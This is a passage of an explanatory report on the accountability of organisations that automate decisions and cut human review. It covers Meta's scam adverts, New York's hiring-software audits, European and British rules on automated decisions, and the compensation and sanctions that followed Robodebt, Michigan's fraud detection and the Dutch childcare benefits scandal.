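In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz tested whether adverts promising a return of 10% a week could run in those other countries. He created the adverts and placed them through agencies that rent out protected accounts. He could not run them in Taiwan or Singapore, but they ran in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, where more than 20,000 users saw them. He told those who replied that it was a test.

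Meta's staff concluded that checks enforced in only some places would mostly move scams to others. They planned to announce worldwide verification in the first half of 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents record that the leadership had changed its mind, but not why.

Japan considered a similar rule but did not adopt one. Japanese regulators judged Meta partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of adverts on the company's platforms. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for days at a time, and a prominent legislator said that fraudulent adverts were decreasing.

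Stone replied that deleting these adverts isn't misleading, because Meta also removes them from its platforms. The deletions did protect some users, but once staff had cleaned up the results that regulators were likely to see, those results no longer represented the rest of Meta's adverts. A regulator could avoid this by drawing a random sample from all adverts, because Meta couldn't predict which ones would be checked. *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a consumer group's lawsuit against Meta cites the Japanese episode. Meta says that the allegations misrepresent its work.

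Of the three fixes, identity checks come closest to restoring a power to stop something. In Taiwan, an unverified advertiser can't run an advert, and the government can fine Meta for letting one through. It fined Meta four times in 2025, for a total of about $590,000. But the check controls who may advertise rather than how the software delivers adverts, and Taiwan has no authority over the adverts it sends to other countries.

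### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers to commission an independent audit before they use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote. They must repeat the audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it recommends 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. For software that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

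*Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of these measures, argues that the second, which compares the share of each group scoring above the median, can't reliably detect bias. If half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

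Audits may also differ depending on who carries them out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can sometimes use data from other employers, so an audit may describe a different company's applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the law's problems. Their firm developed software for these audits, so they know the practical difficulties but also have a product to promote.

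### Nineteen audits

Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Nobody knows how many of the city's employers had to publish one, so the low count doesn't prove widespread disobedience. If each audit came from a different employer, the compliance rate would be 76% with 25 employers using software the law covers, but under 2% with 1,000.

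The law's definition makes this hard to settle. It covers software that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this definition to three situations: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiter gives the software's score and the CV equal weight therefore needs no audit.

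That exemption makes sense if the recruiter weighs both. But outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives the score, and one with 15 seconds per application may just follow it. An employer can therefore avoid the law by claiming that a person decides, much as Wagner feared operators would under European data protection law.

An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such software, has decided that the definition doesn't cover its software, or is breaking the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city had the same difficulty when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to a newsletter that 100percentbronx (2025) reposted.

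### What the comptroller found

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the city's law on these tools to the public. The department also enforces the law, relying mostly on complaints. In December 2025 the comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system ineffective.

Auditors made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring software. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department received very few complaints, but that is weak evidence that employers were complying, since many applicants don't know that software has assessed them and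 most of the test calls never reached it.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including doubts about auditors' independence and their data. Nobody has confirmed these violations. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison leaves out employers that ignored the law altogether.

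The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and make more use of the city's technology experts. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to study why it gets so few complaints, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the possible violations the comptroller had found. Better complaint tracking should mainly help applicants who already suspect that software rejected them.

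Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it wouldn't give anyone new authority over the software. A candidate can ask for a different selection process, which at best exempts that one candidate from the software. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day. But an employer that notifies its candidates and publishes an impact ratio of 0.4 has complied with this law and can keep using the software.

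## Who was held responsible, and under which rules

New York's law makes employers publish figures about their hiring software but doesn't require a person to look at any application. European and British laws give people some rights to human review. None of these laws forbids operators from cutting human reviewers after launch, though some make it harder or riskier.

### Europe's right to human intervention

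Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the operator must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

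Suppose an online bank has 40 staff who check every loan application its software marks for refusal. The bank dismisses 36 of them and lets the software refuse applications without human review. It would struggle to argue that automation is necessary for its loan contracts, because it used to make the same loans with human review. But it could ask applicants for explicit consent and keep the remaining four staff to review refusals on request. Article 22 would then allow the bank to replace review of every refusal with review on request, which helps only applicants who ask.

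The bank could instead keep all 40 reviewers and give them 12 seconds per case, hoping that their involvement takes the decisions outside Article 22. The EU Court of Justice made this riskier in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could refuse to explain the score by saying that the lender had made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing how the agency had calculated it.

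The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less clear how it applies when the software and the reviewers are in the same company. Someone also has to show how strongly the lender relied on the score, and a high acceptance rate alone is not enough to show this.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an operator must explain about an automated decision. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An operator may be able to meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by supplying only a mathematical formula. If the operator claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information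 to a regulator or court, which decides what the customer may see.

An applicant who learns that an old, settled debt caused a refusal can point out the mistake, even if the bank's reviewer missed it. The ruling therefore makes nominal review easier to expose. But it doesn't require the bank to have a person review the decision beforehand, so it wouldn't stop the bank from dismissing the 36 staff.

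### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act comes closest to preventing cuts to human oversight. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them for effective human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use the output. According to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the organisation that uses the system has a separate duty to choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

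That duty lasts as long as the organisation uses the system. A bank that took away its reviewers' authority to approve a loan would therefore break the law even if it had complied at launch. But the Act sets no minimum number of reviewers or time per case, and for most systems it doesn't require a person to check every decision. The bank could argue that four competent people with the power to intervene are enough.

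*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for making the builder responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, when the bias also depends on how and where people use the system. For example, a software company can put a warning in the manual, but it doesn't set the quotas at a bank that uses the software. According to the paper, the awareness requirement is also likely to be hard to enforce. Even if regulators could enforce it, a warning might achieve little. In Skitka's flight simulator, telling students to verify the aid's instructions made no measurable difference.

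These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products covered by EU safety law.

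The Act also has a grace period for systems already in use. Under its original text, a private company with such a system has to comply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Dismissing reviewers doesn't obviously change the software's design, so a bank might introduce a system in 2027, cut its reviewers in 2028 and remain exempt. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply, even if the design hasn't changed.

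Many of the systems that have done serious harm would fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The high-risk list includes decisions about public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation or checks on advertisers. The Dutch risk model, which learned from earlier benefit applications, would probably count as AI. But the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't cover a European copy of Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26.

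### Britain's looser rule

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. The old restriction on automated decisions now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate other significant decisions without asking for consent or showing that automation is necessary for a contract. It must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

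A British bank could therefore dismiss the 36 reviewers openly, as long as it kept enough staff to handle requests for human review. It couldn't avoid these safeguards by keeping a nominal reviewer, because the Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The British rule has some merit. Wagner worried that restrictions on automated decisions encourage organisations to add a powerless reviewer, and a bank that may automate openly has less reason to add one. But the rule relies on refused applicants knowing their rights and using them. It would work better if banks also had to check a random sample of refusals.

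### Robodebt's two settlements

Robodebt's victims received compensation because their debts had no legal basis, not because Australia had broken a rule about human review. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. The government later refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of about $112 million, which would have been less than $300 each if divided equally among the 381,000 people who had repaid money.

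The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. According to Beach, these documents allowed the lawyers to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. This claim requires that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Two members of the class action tried to reopen the 2021 settlement, and the government agreed to a new one before the appeal was heard.

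Beach approved the settlement in June 2026. The government must pay $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million in costs, on top of the earlier $112 million. Because the case settled, no court decided whether officials had committed misfeasance.

About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). After a $35 million commission for the company that funded the lawsuit, that leaves an average of about $3,500 each, but the payments vary widely:

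- People who repaid some of an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they had repaid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them.
- People with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, which can award up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness.
- If a debt contributed to someone's death, people close to them can claim for a psychiatric illness of their own.
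- People whose debts rested on income details they had supplied themselves after receiving a letter get nothing.

The last group may include people who confirmed a correct annual total without knowing how the software would use it, though any debt the software then calculated by averaging should qualify for payment. The number of people who registered is less than a third of the 433,000 who had unlawful debts, and any unclaimed money goes back to the government. Services Australia expects to finish fixed payments by March 2027 and begin individual payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), so someone who received a false debt in 2016 may wait 12 years for full compensation.

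The New Daily puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which exceeds what the government had expected to save from the whole package of welfare measures. In terms of the cost model, lawsuits eventually moved much of the harm back to the operator. But the money came years later from taxpayers, not from the officials who had promised the savings. An official who expects to have changed jobs by then has little reason to worry about that cost.

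### What happened to Robodebt's officials

The Australian Public Service Commission investigated 16 current and former officials and announced in September 2024 that 12 of them had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It named only two, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. It found that one of them, Kathryn Campbell, had breached the code 12 times, including by failing to make sure that the department sought legal advice in 2017 and by restarting averaging that August when she knew, or should have known, that the debts might be inaccurate. The commission did not uphold an allegation that she had misled Cabinet.

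Her successor, Renée Leon, was found to have committed 13 breaches. One finding was that in March 2019 she told the Ombudsman that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Leon said she had acted with integrity. The royal commission noted that she was the first to take steps to end the scheme, but the public service found that she was too slow to stop averaging after the Solicitor-General's advice.

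Neither former department head could be punished because both had left the public service. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* recounts that Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former department heads. For five years, the two must disclose the findings if asked when they seek work with the public service. Of the ten other people found to have broken the code, only four still worked in the public service. The recommended penalties for those four were reprimands, fines and demotions, but one retired before receiving any.

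The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the Robodebt royal commission had referred to it. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes it as saying in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose penalties or compensate anyone. An independent inspector then found that the Anti-Corruption Commission's head should have stayed out of the decision because of a close association with one of the six. The Anti-Corruption Commission reconsidered and opened an investigation in 2025.

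The National Anti-Corruption Commission did find new evidence. In March 2026, its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) found that Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled colleagues about the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four had not engaged in serious corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when Cabinet approved the scheme and later became prime minister.

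The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that Australian law bars prosecutors from using the evidence the two gave to the commission, including Withnell's admission that he always knew the plan involved averaging. Prosecutors could have used the pair's earlier evidence to the royal commission, but the anti-corruption commission thought this would leave reasonable doubt about what the two had known and intended.

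This rule protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and without it witnesses might reveal much less. But it also means that an inquiry can establish that an official lied, while prosecutors may be unable to prove it. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the commission for hearing witnesses in private. Public hearings would have let outsiders judge the witnesses, but would not have made the admissions usable in court.

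### Compensation in Michigan and the Netherlands

By August 2017 Michigan had refunded about $21 million to people it had wrongly accused of fraud. The refunds didn't compensate anyone for a bankruptcy or a lost home, and for years it was unclear whether people could sue the state for such harm. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for violations of their due process rights under the state constitution. Within three months the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case, which covered only a few thousand of the accused.

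The agency's director was moved to another post in January 2017. Michigan also changed its law so that the agency can't find someone guilty of fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and reach an independent conclusion. Unlike the European rules, the law plainly forbids the agency to remove the reviewer from these decisions. It doesn't set a minimum time for the review or guarantee enough staff to avoid another backlog like the one after the pandemic.

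The Dutch government went much further with compensation. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and more to those who could show larger losses. It has recognised more than 40,000 parents. The standard payment would be three times the wrongful part of the debt for the parent with the €10,000 bill in the earlier example, but it might cover very little of the losses of a family that lost its home.

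The political consequences were also greater in the Netherlands than in Australia. The junior finance minister responsible for the tax authority resigned in December 2019, and the whole government resigned in January 2021, after the parliamentary committee's report. But Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the same four parties in a new government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case, partly because Dutch law gives the state immunity for such acts. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data, but the state was both paying and receiving the money.

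### Meta's scam adverts and Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is an obstacle for people who lose money to scam adverts, one that benefit claimants didn't face. It protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection doesn't cover material that the platform helped to create.

In March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on two lawsuits about similar scams. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors had clicked on adverts that led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to buy shares in a Chinese company. The shares became nearly worthless. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), the investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the text and images, and that the scammers had run at least 86 versions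 of adverts featuring one woman. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used without permission. They complained about how Meta's software had targeted and spread the adverts.

Seeborg let the investors' case continue because Meta might have helped write the false claims. He dismissed the professionals' case because the scammers alone had created the falsehoods and Meta had provided only neutral tools to distribute them. Mondaq's *How To Survive A Section 230 Defense* notes that another judge refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit, *Forrest v. Meta*, in 2024.

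Meta also argued that it hadn't known the investors' adverts were fraudulent, because software had reviewed them. Seeborg called this argument "confounding" and wrote that Meta couldn't claim ignorance on the basis of its own choice to screen adverts with software. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) objects that he never explained when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. This is a fair legal objection, because software may scan an advert without detecting what would be obvious to a person. But it would be worse to hold that a company knows only what its employees have seen, because it could then reduce its legal risk by dismissing its reviewers.

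In June, less than three months after the investors' success, Seeborg dismissed their case under a federal law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements about shares. The investors had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements, to get past Section 230, but that argument brought their claim under the securities law's ban. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed two more lawsuits, over losses of nearly $30 million, for the same reason. Meta also defeated a lawsuit about fraudulent property adverts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026).

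The financial professionals filed a new complaint. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that after they conceded a key point, Meta again relied on Section 230. In August the court dismissed the case a second time because the complaint's theory was "not entirely clear", but allowed one more attempt (Price, *Meta Beats Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Again* (2026)). A separate case by the Consumer Federation of America was still in dispute in July, when the group argued that Section 230 doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)).

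Defenders of Section 230 argue, with good reason, that liability would lead platforms to ban too many honest users. In the earlier example, a wrongful ban did $1,900 of harm and each remaining fraudster cost Meta $100, so Meta's best threshold for a ban was 95%. If lawsuits added $375 to the average cost of each fraudster, that threshold would fall to 80%. Meta would then ban more fraudsters, but about one in seven of the advertisers it banned at a score of 85% would be honest. The argument is weaker for adverts than for ordinary posts, because Meta reviews adverts before they run and is paid for them. It could use some of that money to have people check doubtful advertisers.

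### What the cases with consequences had in common

The table compares the four cases. No single document marks the start of Meta's problem, so the warning listed is its staff's estimate of how many valid reports about fraudsters the company mishandled.

| Case | Early warning on record | Date stopped | Who paid | Were individuals sanctioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014, in-house legal advice | November 2019 | Australian government | Yes, some serving staff; nobody prosecuted |
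| Michigan | April 2015, federal lawsuit | Autumn 2015 | State of Michigan | Director moved to another post |
| Dutch childcare benefits | March 2017, senior lawyer's memo | October 2019 | Dutch government | Ministers resigned; no criminal case |
| Meta's scam adverts | 2023, staff estimate that Meta mishandled 96% of valid reports | Continuing in 2026 | Mostly the victims; Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 | None known |

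The Australian and Dutch warnings came from inside the government, and officials were able to ignore them for years. The Michigan warning was a lawsuit, and the agency changed its procedure within months. Robodebt also ended only after people sued. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but a warning seems to work better if the organisation has to answer it in public.

Compulsory disclosure made the clearest difference. Robodebt's two settlements concerned the same scheme and mostly the same people, yet the second provided more than four times as much compensation. The main change was that a royal commission had forced the government to release its documents. A new government had also taken office in 2022 and had less reason to defend its predecessor, so the documents may not fully explain the increase. Reuters obtained Meta's documents through a leak, and plaintiffs usually can't demand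 more unless their case survives a motion to dismiss. The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth passed that stage and have received internal records.

Disclosure of automated decision-making is still rare without an inquiry or a lawsuit. In October 2025 Australia's information regulator checked 23 federal agencies legally allowed to automate decisions. Only four publicly acknowledged doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. People who don't know a decision was automated can't challenge it on that ground.

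A right to sue also matters, but only if the court can correct the fault. Michigan's claimants received damages after the state's highest court allowed them to sue for compensation. Dutch parents could always go to court, but they lost because the judges applied the same all-or-nothing rule as the officials. The investors in *Bouck* could sue, but their case never reached the question of whether Meta's checks were adequate.

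Claimants also have a stronger case if the organisation has made a specific promise. Insurance patients' surviving claims rest on documents that said medical staff would make the decisions. The *Bouck* investors pointed to Meta's terms of service, but Seeborg read the ban on scams as a duty of users and found that Meta had promised no concrete steps to prevent scams. A company that says nothing definite about human review can therefore remove it without breaking a contract, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague unless a law requires them to state who reviews what.

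Sanctions against individuals depended on a record of who had decided what. Investigators could identify Withnell and Wilson because drafts and letters showed what each had told other officials. Meta's leaked documents don't record what Mark Zuckerberg said before the China team paused its work, so outsiders can't tell how far he was responsible. Even a clear record is of limited use if it comes out late, and most of the Australian officials found to have broken the code had left before anyone could demote them. An organisation could avoid both problems by requiring a named manager to sign any decision to cut human review, with a forecast of its effect on errors, and by checking the forecast while the manager still works there.
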